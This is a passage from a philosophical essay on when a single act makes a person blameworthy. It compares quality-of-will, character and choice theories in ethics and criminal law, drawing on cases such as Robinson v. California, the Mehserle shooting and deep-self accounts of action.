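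If blame depends on the will at the moment of acting, one act is enough to deserve it. Suppose that the engineer wrote accurate reports for twenty years, wrote a false one to save Friday's release, and never wrote another. When she wrote the false report, she cared more about the deadline than about being honest with her manager, and he can resent her for it. Her record may give him a reason to forgive her, but it does not change what she was willing to do. Khoury's view is therefore act-focused, like volitionism, but it looks at the quality of the will, while volitionism looks for a choice. If blame depends on lasting character instead, the manager must also ask whether the report came from a lasting trait. If it didn't, she deserves much less blame, and perhaps none.

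He may still need more than one report to know what her will was, because a single false sentence could come from deceit or from a misread log. If he found false sentences in several other reports, each written just before a deadline, he would be surer that she had lied on Thursday. Those reports would be evidence of her will on Thursday, but they would not be part of what made it bad.

Strawson's remarks on the plea "He wasn't himself" seem to favour the view that blame depends on lasting character. He thinks that we resent a person less for what he does under abnormal stress because we normally have to deal with him under normal stress. Someone who holds the present-will view can also explain much of this. Snapping at a colleague takes very little ill will after three nights without sleep and a good deal more after a week's holiday, so the same words show a worse attitude when the speaker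 is rested.

### Bad people and blameworthy people

Levy's chief complaint is that attributionists cannot tell being bad from being blameworthy. He argues that a person can have a fault without being at fault for it, and attributionists admit this when the fault comes from a passing mental illness. His example is Phineas Gage, a sober and hardworking man until an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull. The injury left him antisocial and less able to control his impulses. Under Scanlon's rule, we cannot attribute attitudes to a person if they come from a temporary change of this kind, but we can if the change is permanent and he does not reject his new attitudes. By this rule, Gage became responsible for his bad behaviour once it was clear that he would not recover, which Levy finds very hard to believe.

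In his next version of the case, a neuroscientist makes a man vicious by altering his brain, and she keeps the tissue she removed in a fridge in case she wants to reverse the operation. Under Scanlon's rule, whether the man is to blame for what he does on Monday may depend on whether the fridge breaks down on Tuesday.

This example is very damaging, but only to the version of attributionism on which blame depends on lasting character. If blame depends on the will at the moment of acting, the fridge is irrelevant, because all that matters is whether the man acted with ill will on Monday. But this view implies that he is to blame for Monday's cruelty although someone else implanted it in him, even if she restores his old character the next day. Many people will find that as hard to accept as Scanlon's verdict on Gage.

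Smith answers the general complaint by saying that "bad but not blameworthy" suits dogs and toddlers. Calling a dog vicious warns people to keep away from it, but to call a man cruel is to say that he judges other people's pain to be no reason to hold back, and this challenges him to defend the judgment or give it up. She thinks anyone who calls his judgment bad but denies that he is responsible for it has stopped treating him as someone to reason with. She accepts that he may not be responsible for *becoming* cruel, and that a brutal upbringing can make him open to less serious criticism. Her reply is strong for most adults but weaker for Gage, because how far anyone could reason with him after the accident is one of the things in doubt.

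Levy also attacks the idea that our attitudes are "in principle" under the control of reason. If the steering wheel comes off his car, he is not in control of it, even though cars are controllable in principle. Attributionists can reply that we have a different kind of control over our attitudes. Shoemaker's *Empathic Control* (2022) contrasts voluntary control, exercised by choosing, with evaluative control, which works through judgment. When a woman learns that spiders are harmless and stops fearing them, her fear has responded to her judgment, though she did not choose to stop. This answers Levy about ordinary attitudes, but not about people whose judgments no longer respond to reasons.

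Psychopaths may be unable to grasp that hurting someone counts against an act. Scanlon thinks that a psychopath who cannot grasp this still flouts what he owes to the person he hurts. Levy answers that nobody can flout a requirement he doesn't grasp. He says that if plants turned out to suffer when we pick them, we would have caused a great deal of harm without showing contempt for them.

Talbert (2013), in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, separates two kinds of ignorance that Levy's example blurs. A person who doesn't know that her act will injure someone often has an excuse, but a person who knows it will and doesn't know that injuring people is wrong typically has none. The flower picker doesn't know that she is hurting anything, whereas the psychopath knows that he is hurting someone.

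Talbert applies this to Mr. Potter, the banker in *It's a Wonderful Life*, who keeps $8,000 that George Bailey's uncle has mislaid, hoping that George will be prosecuted and the family's loan company will fail. Talbert agrees with Levy, against FitzPatrick, that it is unreasonable to expect Potter to recognise and correct his moral ignorance, but he still thinks Potter is blameworthy. George can justify his resentment by pointing out that Potter injured him on purpose and for profit, which shows how little Potter cares about George's welfare. If Potter had thought he was helping George, resentment would be out of place. But Potter's act is no less contemptuous because he thinks his methods are permissible. Levy can still ask whether someone who understands no moral reasons at all can show *disrespect* or merely fails to show respect, but Potter does understand some moral reasons.

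The two sides disagree partly because they have different views of what resentment is. If resenting Potter is only thinking that he acted with ill will, George's resentment is accurate and nothing more is needed. Rosen argues that resentment also involves thinking that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. The philosopher Jada Twedt Strabbing thinks it involves thinking that the wrongdoer could have acted with a better will. If either is right, George's resentment could be mistaken even though Potter despises him. Talbert and others have suggested that there may be more than one kind of resentment, in which case each side could be right about a different kind.

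Michael McKenna, a volitionist, concedes in *Putting the lie on the control condition for moral responsibility* that Smith's case has force. He proposes that people can be directly responsible for things they did not choose, provided that they meet a reasonable condition of control. Reis-Dennis (2017), in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, argues that anger and resentment can be justified even when an act reveals nothing significant about the person's judgments, cares or quality of will. On this view, people could justifiably resent Alessandra, who loved the dog she left in the van, but it would be harder to say how resenting her differs from being very upset about the dog.

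Attributionists seem right that George may resent Potter without first finding out how Potter came to think as he does. The volitionists' demand for a fair chance to do better is more persuasive when blame brings a penalty. Scanlon accepts a version of that demand in such cases, agreeing that imposing sanctions raises questions of control and avoidability.

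## Does criminal law punish the choice or the character?

Scanlon's point about sanctions matters most in a criminal court, where blame can lead to prison. In American courts, a prosecutor may not argue that a defendant is guilty because he is a bad man, but after a conviction the judge may consider his whole life in choosing a sentence. Sendor (1996), in *The Relevance of Conduct and Character to Guilt and Punishment*, defends this arrangement against legal theorists who think that guilt itself depends on character. Both sides argue mainly about excuses, which are pleas such as accident, insanity and duress that clear a person who did something the law forbids. They reason that if a plea clears someone by showing that something was missing, the missing thing must be part of what makes people guilty.

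### A choice with a fair opportunity

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave choice theory its standard form in his 1968 book *Punishment and Responsibility*. Hart thought that we should punish people only if, when they acted, they had the normal physical and mental capacities to obey the law and "a fair opportunity to exercise those capacities" (quoted in Finkelstein 2002, *Excuses and Dispositions in Criminal Law*). A small child lacks the capacities. A hunter has them, but if her buckshot bounces off a boulder and hits a bystander she had no reason to expect, she had no fair opportunity to avoid the injury. Someone who meets both conditions and chooses to break the law, without a justification such as saving a town from fire, is guilty.

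Michael Moore defended a similar view in his 1990 article *Choice, Character, and Excuse*. He describes the necessary capacities as those of practical reasoning, which include perceiving, remembering, imagining, feeling emotion and carrying out what one wants to do. Choice theorists judge each crime separately. If the engineer's false report amounted to fraud, they would ask whether she knew it was false, chose to send it and could have sent a true one. Her reports over the previous twenty years, whether honest or dishonest, would not change the answer.

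Arenella (1990), in *Character, Choice and Moral Agency*, doubts that such a choice is enough for moral blame. He describes a person who feels nothing for other people and sees moral rules as arbitrary restraints. This person can obey the law, since he can refrain from stealing a wallet when a policeman is watching, so choice theorists must blame him for a theft as they would anyone else. Arenella thinks a person deserves moral blame only if he can also grasp why a rule matters, want to act on it, and control the parts of his character that get in the way. A choice theorist might reply that the thief is at fault for being so callous, but this relies on his character and requires an earlier choice that made him callous. Such a choice is unlikely if the callousness began in childhood.

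This criticism weakens choice theory more as an account of moral blame than as an account of whom the state may punish. The callous thief could have avoided the penalty, which seems a fair reason to enforce the law against him even if he cannot understand what is wrong with theft. Arenella is describing what a person must be like before any of his choices can earn moral blame, not proposing that courts convict people for their bad characters.

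### Hume and the trait behind the act

Character theorists go further and make a bad trait a condition of guilt. They trace the idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote that actions are "by their very nature, temporary and perishing". A punch is over by the time anyone blames the man who threw it. Hume thought it could not disgrace the man unless it came from something in his character or disposition.

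In 1978 the legal scholar George Fletcher used this idea to argue that a just punishment requires a judgment about the offender's character, because punishment is just only if the offender deserves it, and what he deserves depends on the kind of person he is. Mousourakis's *Character, Choice and Criminal Responsibility* (1998) defends the theory by arguing that a conviction condemns a person's moral worth. He thinks this also explains why intentional crimes are worse than reckless ones, since someone who intends an injury wants it, while someone who knowingly risks it is only indifferent to it.

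Modern character theorists disagree about how a crime must be connected to a character trait. Nicola Lacey holds people responsible only for actions that express their settled dispositions. Richard Brandt, a utilitarian, would punish lawbreakers only if their behaviour resulted from a lasting defect in their motives. George Vuoso combines the two ideas, saying that an act reflects a person's character only if the character caused it, and that an act due to chance clearly does not. Michael Bayles, another leading character theorist, revived Hume's view in a 1982 article.

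On all these versions, an excuse works by blocking the inference from the act to a bad trait. The hunter may be so callous that she would have fired even if she had seen the bystander. But she didn't know he was there, so a jury cannot conclude from the shooting that she is callous. Insanity is harder to explain this way, because a chronic mental illness may give someone a lasting tendency to violence. Sendor suggests that a character theorist would call such a person dangerous but not bad, since having a bad character also requires the capacity to resist one's inclinations.

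### A bank teller at gunpoint

Fletcher's example of duress is a bank teller who opens the safe and gives the money to a stranger. Ordinarily we could infer that the teller is dishonest. But if the stranger is pointing a gun at him, we can infer nothing about his honesty, so he has an excuse.

The case is harder for choice theorists, because the teller knows what he is doing and chooses to lose the bank's money rather than his life. Finkelstein argues that people who commit crimes under threat usually keep control of their actions. She compares a man who robs a bank to save his family with a shipwrecked sailor who pushes another man off a plank that can hold only one of them. Both act deliberately and for much the same reason, so it makes little sense to say that only the robber has lost control.

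A choice theorist can reply that the teller kept his capacities but lost his fair opportunity to obey the law. That seems right, but it leaves open what counts as fair. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, allows the defence only if "a person of reasonable firmness" would also have given way. The jury must then decide how much courage to demand of the teller. Courage is a virtue, so the choice theorist's account also relies on a standard of character, although the jury applies it to a single act.

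Contrary to character theorists, Finkelstein also thinks that people are more responsible for what they do out of character. A settled disposition makes some actions nearly automatic, as when a generous person gives without debating whether to, while acting against a disposition takes more deliberate choice. She accepts the odd consequence that generous people deserve little praise for their generous acts, though they may deserve it for being generous. Many readers will take that consequence as a reason to reject the argument. Her explanation of duress is more plausible. The man who robs a bank to save his family acts from a disposition to protect them, and the law has good reason not to discourage that disposition.

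### Crimes out of character, and characters without crimes

Moore's main example against character theory is the case of Richard Herrin, a Yale student who killed his girlfriend, Bonnie Garland, after she tried to end their relationship. Herrin had no criminal record, and he later complained that his sentence of eight to twenty-five years took too little account of who he really was. Moore accepts that the killing was out of character and thinks that Herrin fully deserved his sentence. The jury had reduced the crime from murder to manslaughter because of extreme emotional disturbance, but Moore argues that character theory would have required an acquittal.

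Character theorists could deny that the killing was out of character. Arenella notes that if a trait is a pattern of past behaviour, anything new will look out of character, but if it consists of lasting desires, fears and ways of seeing things, most surprising acts will reflect one. Herrin's act may have shown how he had always been disposed to respond to a kind of loss he had never suffered. This reply lets the theory support the verdict but makes it much less useful, because if nearly every crime reflects some lasting trait, few defendants can argue that theirs did not.

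This reply works less well in other cases. Sendor imagines a lawyer with a spotless record who, in a crisis, takes money from one client's account to pay for urgent work for another client, who is poor. He means to return it by evening, but someone notices it is missing. He is guilty of embezzlement, but we have little reason to think he has a lasting tendency to steal.

The opposite difficulty is that character theory seems to allow punishment without a crime. Moore asks why we should wait for an act if bad character deserves punishment. Psychiatrists might find that a man has violent traits even though he has never hurt anyone. Sendor adds the case of a woman who has served her sentence for an assault that came from her bad character. If her character hasn't changed, the police could arrest her again as she leaves prison.

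Fletcher answers that courts limit themselves to one wrongful act to protect the defendant's privacy. In his view, God might judge people on their whole lives, but the state should not. Sendor replies that judges examine a defendant's whole life at sentencing and detectives investigate it deeply before trial. He also finds it strange that courts would deliberately ignore what makes someone guilty.

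Sendor then offers Fletcher a better argument, that only a crime can reliably prove a bad character. But if that were why the law requires an act, prosecutors could strengthen the proof with other evidence of the defendant's character. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally forbid this unless the defendant raises the subject first. Courts also convict people who have reformed since their crimes. Sendor instead argues that people can control their actions better than their inclinations, so the state must prove a criminal act before it may judge the rest of a person's life.

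### Punishing what someone is

Under section 2.01 of the Model Penal Code, nobody is guilty of an offence unless the case against him rests on conduct that includes a voluntary act, or on a failure to do something he was physically able to do. Sarch (2017) observes in *Who Cares What You Think?* that this requirement is easy to satisfy. A driver who kills someone while asleep did not act voluntarily at that moment, but he did when he felt extremely sleepy and kept driving. Possessing something can also count as an act. But the rule protects a man who hits his partner in his sleep, and a man who would like to bomb a mosque but has done nothing about it.

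The Supreme Court made a related rule part of constitutional law in Robinson v. California (1962). A California statute made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", and the trial judge had told the jury that it could convict Lawrence Robinson for addiction alone. The Court held that punishing him for this was cruel and unusual. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that an addict would be continuously guilty, whether or not he had ever used drugs in California, and that even one day in prison would be too much for the "crime" of having a common cold.

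Six years later, in Powell v. Texas, the Court considered an act as well as a condition. A Texas court had fined Leroy Powell, a chronic alcoholic, for being drunk in public, and he argued that his disease compelled him to do it. He lost five to four. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for four of the five, said that Texas had punished Powell for being drunk in public on a particular occasion, not for being an alcoholic. Justice Byron White doubted that a state could punish an addict for giving in to an irresistible urge, but he voted with them because Powell hadn't shown that he was unable to stay off the streets that night.

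City of Grants Pass v. Johnson (2024) concerned an Oregon city that penalised people for camping on public land, which included sleeping there with a blanket. Homeless residents argued that this punished them for being homeless, because they had nowhere else to sleep. The Court ruled against them by six votes to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the city had banned an action, whether the camper was homeless, a backpacker on holiday or a student protester. He thought the ban on cruel and unusual punishments mainly limits how a government may punish, not what it may make a crime. The Court still left in place Robinson's bar on punishing "mere status". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, agreed with the residents because people with no home cannot avoid sleeping outside.

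These cases support choice theory only in part. They prevent a state from punishing someone for a trait or condition alone, as choice theorists would want. But Hart also required a fair opportunity to obey, and someone who has nowhere else to sleep may not have that opportunity. The Court has not read that requirement into the ban on cruel and unusual punishments.

### Cowardly acts and cowards

A court can require an act and still judge it by a standard of character. Gardner, in *The Gist of Excuses*, notes that nobody is a thief in English law unless she acted dishonestly. If she pocketed somebody's cash as part of a practical joke, or to save the owner from embarrassment, she may have been childish or meddlesome but she was probably not dishonest. A jury can decide whether she acted dishonestly on one occasion without deciding whether she is a dishonest *person*, which depends on how she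 tends to act.

Gardner uses this distinction against the Humean account of excuses, on which a cowardly act need not count against someone who isn't usually a coward. He answers that a cowardly act always shows the person in a cowardly light, even if it is her first. One such act doesn't make her a coward, but he thinks a coward is simply someone who tends to act in cowardly ways, so the act is already the beginning of that tendency rather than a mere symptom of something hidden inside her. Moore objects that character, on this view, tells us little about a person, and Gardner replies that there is less to a person than most people imagine.

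An excuse therefore has to show that the act was not cowardly. The teller did something wrong when he gave away the bank's money, but the act wasn't cowardly if he showed as much courage as anyone could properly ask of him. Gardner's own example is a young soldier at a checkpoint who expects a terrorist attack. A motorist reaches for her documents, he thinks she is reaching for a gun, and he shoots her. He can't excuse himself by saying that he has always been prone to panic. To be excused, he must have been as level-headed as a soldier in that post should be.

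Gardner's argument seems sound even for those who reject his account of what a trait is. We can call an act cowardly because the person was moved by fear and let it outweigh her duty, both of which happened on that one occasion. Lamond (2024), in *Culpability and Moral Vice*, makes a similar point about selfish acts while discussing a theory by Andrew Simester. A person is culpable because she failed in this way on this occasion, so a single lapse can be as culpable as a habitual one.

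### How much disregard does an act show?

Several criminal lawyers now take the middle position that a crime is culpable to the extent that it shows insufficient regard for other people's interests. In Peter Westen's version, a person is blameworthy for a forbidden act if disrespect for the interests the law protects motivated it. This is close to the idea of quality of will. Like character theory, it bases blame on an attitude behind the choice, but the attitude need not be lasting.

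It is difficult to say how much disregard a particular act shows. Sarch argues that this can differ from the amount of disregard that caused the act. In Sarch's example, Jack and Jill each use software to skim fractions of a cent from other people's bank accounts, taking $500 in all. Jack thinks it is a harmless prank. Jill hates her neighbours and would kill them if she could, but she is ill and far away, and this is the most harm she can do. A court would convict the two of equally serious offences, although Jill's petty theft would be a terrible crime if culpability matched the ill will that caused the act.

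Criminal law also does not punish all the disregard an observer could infer. Charlie intends to kill his uncle and goes for a drive to think about when to do it. He drives carelessly and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Confessing his plan in court would show that he was willing to commit murder, but it would not make the careless killing murder.

Sarch's solution, the manifestation account, is to find the smallest failure of regard that could have led someone to do what the offender did, given the circumstances as she believed them to be. *Too Objective for Culpability?* (Sarch 2023) illustrates this with a car theft and invented numbers. The reasons for taking the car deserve a weight of 1 and the reasons against it deserve 10. The thief hates the owner, so she gives those reasons weights of 20 and 2 instead. Her weights are off by 19 and 8, a total of 27.

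But nobody needs to be that wrong to steal the car. The reasons for stealing it only have to weigh slightly more in a person's mind than the reasons against. Someone who raised the 1 to 10.1 and left the 10 alone would steal it, and so would someone who lowered the 10 to 0.9 and left the 1 alone. The total error is 9.1 in both cases, so the theft manifests that much insufficient regard. The remaining 17.9 of error is real, but the theft doesn't manifest it. Sarch defends this leniency as an ideal for the criminal law, which should assume that people are no worse than their actions require.

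Alec Walen objects that this measures how wrong the act was, not how culpable the person was, because it largely ignores what her will was like. Sarch replies that the act counts as culpable only if a real failure in the person's motivation helped cause it. He adds that the account never attributes more ill will to her than she had. He imagines a reluctant thief who gives the reasons against stealing their full weight of 10 but gives the reasons for it a weight of 10.1. Her total error is also 9.1, exactly what the account attributes to her.

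This reply shows that the figure is true of each thief, since each was at least that badly motivated. But much of Walen's objection survives, because the hateful thief and the reluctant one receive the same score although their wills are very different. Sarch can accept this because he is explaining verdicts, and a judge may still consider motives at sentencing. His account would be much less convincing as an explanation of how much resentment each thief deserves from the car's owner.

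For crimes under threat, Sarch instead asks how a person of reasonable firmness would have weighed the reasons under the same pressure. If such a person would also have opened the safe, the teller's act was still wrong, but it did not manifest insufficient regard.

Carelessness is harder to explain as disregard. Lamond discusses Adomako, an anaesthetist who failed to notice that an oxygen tube had come loose during an operation, and whose patient died. As far as anyone can tell, he cared about the patient and panicked. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for manslaughter, but it is hard to find any disregard in what he did. Sarch leaves open how his account should treat people who should have seen a risk but did not.

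When a person does know what she is doing, the account considers only what she believed on that one occasion, which reasons those beliefs gave her, and what she did. If the engineer's false report had been a crime, a court could ask how little she must have cared about honesty, compared with Friday's release, to write it. The answer would be the same whether she had lied every week or never before. But she must have responded to those reasons in some way when she wrote the report. If she had typed it in her sleep, it would manifest no disregard for honesty, however little she cared about honesty when awake.

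## When does one act express the person who did it?

If the engineer had typed the false report in her sleep, her manager might still have guessed from it that Friday's release was weighing on her. The report would have been evidence of her worry, but it would not have expressed any attitude toward him. Similarly, a yawn in a lecture may be evidence that a student went to bed late, but it expresses no judgment about the speaker. If the student yawns on purpose to show how dull he finds her, the yawn does express a judgment.

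How strongly an act counts as evidence of an attitude depends partly on what the observer already knows. Whether the act expresses that attitude depends on how the act came about, and possibly nobody can tell. The engineer's lie expresses her willingness to deceive her manager even if he believes it and learns nothing about her. If she confesses a year later, the confession will be excellent evidence that she was willing to deceive him when she lied, but it will probably express remorse.

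The view that an act expresses whatever attitude caused it is too simple, though it fits the case of someone who treads on Strawson's hand out of malice.

### Acting from what one cares about

Sripada's *Self-expression* (2015) defends a "deep self" theory, on which people are responsible only for acts that express the attitudes most fundamental to who they are. He thinks these attitudes are a person's cares. Suppose Katya wants to catch a bus to get to class, wants to get to class to become a doctor, and wants to become a doctor to relieve suffering, which she wants for its own sake. To count as a care, this last desire must also be one she wants to keep, so that part of her would mind taking a pill that erased it, though she might happily lose a craving for mints. It must dispose her to judge that relieving suffering is good, and her feelings must rise and fall with how well the sufferers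 do. A person can be wrong about her own cares, because they depend on how her attitudes work in her, not on what she thinks of them.

According to Sripada, an act expresses a motive if and only if the motive exerts a strong enough influence *in favour of* that act during the mental processes that produce the act. An act expresses the person's self if and only if the motive it expresses is one of her cares.

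The words "in favour of" matter because of cases like Jimmy's. Jimmy's son has gone missing in Afghanistan, and Jimmy worries until he gets a headache and takes an aspirin. His care for his son caused him to take the aspirin, but taking it doesn't express that care, because the care only gave him the headache and never counted in favour of taking aspirin.

A person's cares can lead to an act slowly or quickly, with or without the person noticing. Juan weighs staying at work against watching his son's baseball game, and his love for his son tips him toward the game. Yuko smiles at a stranger, sees the stranger's face light up, and enjoys it because she cares about other people's happiness. She gradually becomes someone who smiles at strangers, and her smiles express that care even if she would be surprised to see them on film. Jill decides on a whim to go to an amusement park and says the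 idea came from nowhere. Sripada suspects that something she cares about, perhaps the company of friends, made the idea attractive. If it truly came from nowhere, his condition implies that her trip doesn't express her self.

Jimmy's case is easy because an aspirin does nothing for his son. A fluke is harder to rule out when the act serves the desire that caused it. Suppose the engineer wants the release to go ahead, and the thought of lying for it unnerves her so much that her hand jerks and sends last week's report, which says that every test passed. Her desire caused the false report, which gets her what she wanted, but she hasn't lied. Sripada's condition can exclude this case if a jolt of nerves is not the kind of influence he means. That seems a fair reading, because he describes motivation as a pull toward acts that would bring about what the person wants, and her nerves would have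 jerked her hand just as hard if the button had cancelled the release.

### Acting from a desire, or for want of one

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder offer a different account in their 2014 book *In Praise of Desire*. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) quotes their definition, on which a person is blameworthy for a wrong action to the extent that the action manifests either an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or an absence of intrinsic desires for what is right or good. The action must manifest the desire or absence "through being rationalized by it (or them)".

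An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. The right or the bad can be "complete or partial", so a desire for honesty counts as a desire for the right, because honesty is one part of what is right. The person must also have the correct concept of what she desires. If John wants to press a button because it is red, he doesn't want anything bad, even if pressing it will throw Mary to the floor.

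A desire rationalizes an act when it makes the act reasonable from the person's point of view, given what she believes. It explains the act by rationalizing it only if it produces the act *because* it makes the act reasonable. The engineer's desire for a Friday release rationalized sending a false report, but the report went out because her hand jerked, not because the desire made sending it reasonable. Jimmy's love for his son doesn't rationalize taking aspirin at all.

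Sripada considers a young father who goes to a dance club instead of his daughter's birthday party. His absence seems to express how little he cares about her, but a lack of care can't motivate anyone to act. Sripada replies that the father has a settled ranking that puts partying far ahead of his daughter, and that this ranking supports going to the club. Arpaly and Schroeder's definition doesn't need this step, because it includes the absence of good desires as well as the presence of bad ones.

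Nearly everybody lacks some good desire, though, so an act expresses that lack only if the lack helps to explain the act. A kind hunter who believed what the callous hunter in the last section believed would have fired too, so the shot doesn't express callousness. By contrast, a father who loved his daughter and knew about the party would have had a strong reason to skip the club.

The two accounts also differ over passing attitudes. If John's one moment of spite made him want Mary to suffer for its own sake, his act meets Arpaly and Schroeder's definition. On Sripada's account, it matters whether the spite came from something John cares about, such as his standing in the office.

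### How much of the person must an act show?

Jeeves nearly always obeys his disagreeable boss, but one day, after yet another insult, he angrily tells him to back off. Critics say that a deep self theory implies that Jeeves isn't responsible for the outburst, because it doesn't fit his deferential self. Sripada answers that a self can contain conflicting cares, and that an act needs to express only one of them. Jeeves cares about pleasing people in authority, but he may also care about being treated with a little respect. If he had been in a blind rage caused by a mental disorder, and nothing he cared about had supported the outburst, he would be less responsible for it, or not responsible at all.

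If an act expresses a person whenever it comes from any one of their cares, it is difficult to say why some acts don't. Harry Frankfurt's example is a drug addict who hates his addiction, fights it and always loses. He enjoys the drug and presumably cares about pleasure, so taking it would seem to express him. Sripada replies that the addict ranks his health and relationships far above that pleasure, so taking the drug doesn't express his self. But Sripada also wants to say that a dieter who gives in to cake expresses a real flaw, such as self-indulgence, although she too cares deeply about her health. He therefore has to find a flaw in the dieter that the addict lacks, and with real people this will often be guesswork. McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One’s Deep Self?*, objects that the theory holds people responsible for their relapses while they are struggling to recover.

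Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) had earlier proposed, in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, that an act can express a person to a greater or lesser degree. On their view, an act reflects more on a person the better its motives are integrated with the rest of her attitudes, which depends on how deep the motives go and how little they conflict with her other deep attitudes. They deny that reason, or any other single part of the mind, is the "real" self. A theft reflects very little on a kleptomaniac who is horrified by stealing, and a great deal on a contented thief. The engineer's lie after twenty honest years would fall somewhere in between.

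One test of the whole self view is an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, in which he is walking with a companion who stops and gives $20 to someone in need, apparently out of concern for that person. Arden Ali asks us to imagine that the companion is usually mean to strangers. Hurka thinks the gift is fully praiseworthy anyway. If he is right, a good motive on one occasion is enough for full praise, however out of character it is. The recipient would have little reason to be less grateful on learning how the giver treats other people. The whole self view seems more plausible as a measure of how typical the gift was of the giver than of how much praise he deserves for it.

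People can also have two motives of equal strength. Suppose the engineer cares as much about her manager's trust as about Friday's release, and she sends the false report. For Sripada, the report expresses her care about the release, and a truthful report would have expressed her care about his trust. For Arpaly and Schroeder, either report would reflect on her only partly, because each motive conflicts with an equally deep one.

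The false report can't express a preference for the release over his trust, because she has no such preference. It does show that she cares no more about his trust than about a deadline, and he can fairly resent that, but this would have been just as true if she had told him the truth. The act expresses one of her two motives. The fact that she acted on that motive rather than the other expresses nothing more about her, whether or not anything determined her choice in advance.

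### Huckleberry Finn turns Jim in

Deep self theorists say that a person is responsible for an act *only if* it expresses her deep self. Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, argues that this is false. He imagines a version of Huck Finn who overcomes his reluctance and hands Jim over. This Huck cares about Jim just as the original does, and none of his cares favours handing Jim over. He acts on a judgment he absorbed from the people around him. According to Sripada's theory he isn't responsible, yet most readers would blame him.

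A deep self theorist might say that this Huck must care a little about property, or about what the neighbours think. Rudy-Hiller answers that a rule can move people who don't care about it. Someone may keep a kosher diet from childhood and then realise that she has been following rules that mean nothing to her. He adds that an ingenious theorist can find a care behind almost any act, even the reluctant addict's, and that the theory then no longer excuses the people it was meant to excuse.

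Sripada could reply, as he did about the young father, that Huck must rank something above Jim's freedom. But the only sign of such a ranking is the act it is supposed to explain. Rudy-Hiller's conclusion is more convincing. Huck treats the town's rules as a good enough reason to send Jim back into slavery, which shows an objectionable lack of regard for him even if Huck does it only once. So an act may have to express *some* attitude toward other people for the person to be blameworthy, but that attitude need not be deep-seated.

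### Slips of the tongue and hand

Sometimes an act fits none of the person's attitudes. In *Out of Habit*, Amaya uses "slip" for a mistake in which someone sets out to do a thing she knows how to do and, without changing her mind, does something else. For example, she writes last year's date on a cheque in January, or drives to her old house a week after moving. Amaya's father used to call him by the name of the father's youngest brother, whom the father had looked after as a boy. This was evidence of the father's past, but it didn't express a belief that his son was his brother.

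Other slips are terrible. On 1 January 2009 Johannes Mehserle, a police officer in Oakland, California, was trying to arrest Oscar Grant on a station platform. He warned Grant that he would use his taser, pinned him down, drew his gun and shot him dead. Mehserle said he had confused the two weapons. The prosecution found this unbelievable, because the weapons feel different and he carried them on opposite sides. The defence replied that he had trained for many hours with the gun and only a few with the taser. Immediately after the shot, Mehserle put his hands to his head and said in disbelief that he had shot Grant. A court convicted him of manslaughter and sentenced him to two years in prison.

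Amaya accepts that Mehserle slipped and thinks the error was in how he carried out his decision. He contrasts this with two other mistakes by officers. One officer mistook a man having a diabetic seizure for an attacker and tasered him. The other lost his temper and tasered a suspect for 30 seconds, when the limit was 5. A misjudgment or a loss of temper may well express something about an officer's attitude to suspects. In a slip, the person's judgment and resolve stay the same, but a habit takes over carrying them out. For Amaya, a habit is a disposition to carry out an intention in a way that the person has rehearsed and that has worked before.

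A slip still involves an intention. Mehserle meant to subdue Grant, and reaching to his right side was his practised way of subduing people. So his movement expressed that intention, but not a wish to shoot Grant. This conclusion applies only to his choice of weapon. The reasons for the arrest may have been flimsy, and some witnesses said Grant was cooperating. Amaya allows that racial prejudice could help explain why Mehserle decided to use a weapon on him at all, and that decision could express disregard for Grant even though the slip did not.

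Slips are difficult to recognise. Amaya, in *The Argument from Slips*, compares them to perceptual illusions, because a slip feels to the person making it just like doing what they meant to do. Other people often mistake a disastrous slip for ill will, as he says of the Oakland case. The engineer could slip too. If she has sent "All tests passed" every Thursday for years, she might intend to report the failure but type the usual sentence. Her manager would receive exactly the same words as in the lie. Reis-Dennis thinks that blame doesn't require an act to disclose anything about the person, so he could allow the manager to be angry with her anyway. On the other accounts, the manager needs to know how the sentence came about.

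### Meaning well and doing it badly

Amaya's slips are failures of execution, and people praise and blame one another for execution. Madigan (2023), in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility*, argues that praise and blame therefore respond to two things, quality of will and competence of will. Competence of will is how skilfully a person turns her will into action. Madigan is arguing against the view, expressed by Hume, that we look at acts only as signs of the motives behind them.

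Madigan compares two performers who care equally and try equally hard. One is superb and the other fumbles, and only the first deserves admiration, so the admiration can't be a response to their wills alone. To show that it isn't a response to the results either, Madigan imagines a kicker in American football who badly misdirects a kick that would win the game. A hawk seizes the ball and drops it between the posts. His team wins, as it would have with a good kick, but nobody should praise him for it. Since the will and the result are the same in both cases, the remaining difference is how well he performed.

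Madigan applies this to moral praise using the example of Pierre, the rich landowner in Tolstoy's *War and Peace*. Pierre orders his stewards to lighten the work of the peasants on his estates and to build schools. He doesn't notice that the peasants have to build the schools themselves, or that nursing mothers excused from his fields now work harder on their own plots. He means well, but Madigan thinks he deserves pity more than admiration. Conversely, Professor Chaos, a character in the cartoon *South Park*, wants to ruin his town and tries to do it by swapping the knives and forks in restaurants. We laugh at him instead of resenting him. Madigan thinks we react in these ways because we need to live and work together, so we care about how people perform as well as what they intend.

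The argument works well for praise. It is less convincing as a claim that moral blame requires competence, because Professor Chaos's plan is harmless even when it succeeds. If a man puts sugar in his wife's tea every morning, believing it to be arsenic, he is as incompetent as Professor Chaos, and his wife would still blame him if she found out. His incompetence may spare him a murder conviction, but it doesn't make his will any better.

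Madigan's distinction is useful for working out what an act expresses, whether or not competence affects moral blame. A bad result may show that someone is clumsy, untrained or badly organised without showing how much she cares. This makes the case of Adomako, the anaesthetist who missed a loose oxygen tube, easier to understand, because his failure reflected on his competence.

### What expression requires

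The accounts disagree about which attitudes count, but they can agree that an act expresses something about a person's will when three conditions all hold.

1. She has an attitude, or lacks one, in a way that belongs to her. Patty Hearst, an heiress whom a radical group kidnapped and indoctrinated, took part in an armed bank robbery for the group. Sripada thinks that attitudes her captors had drilled into her probably drove the robbery, so it didn't express her self.
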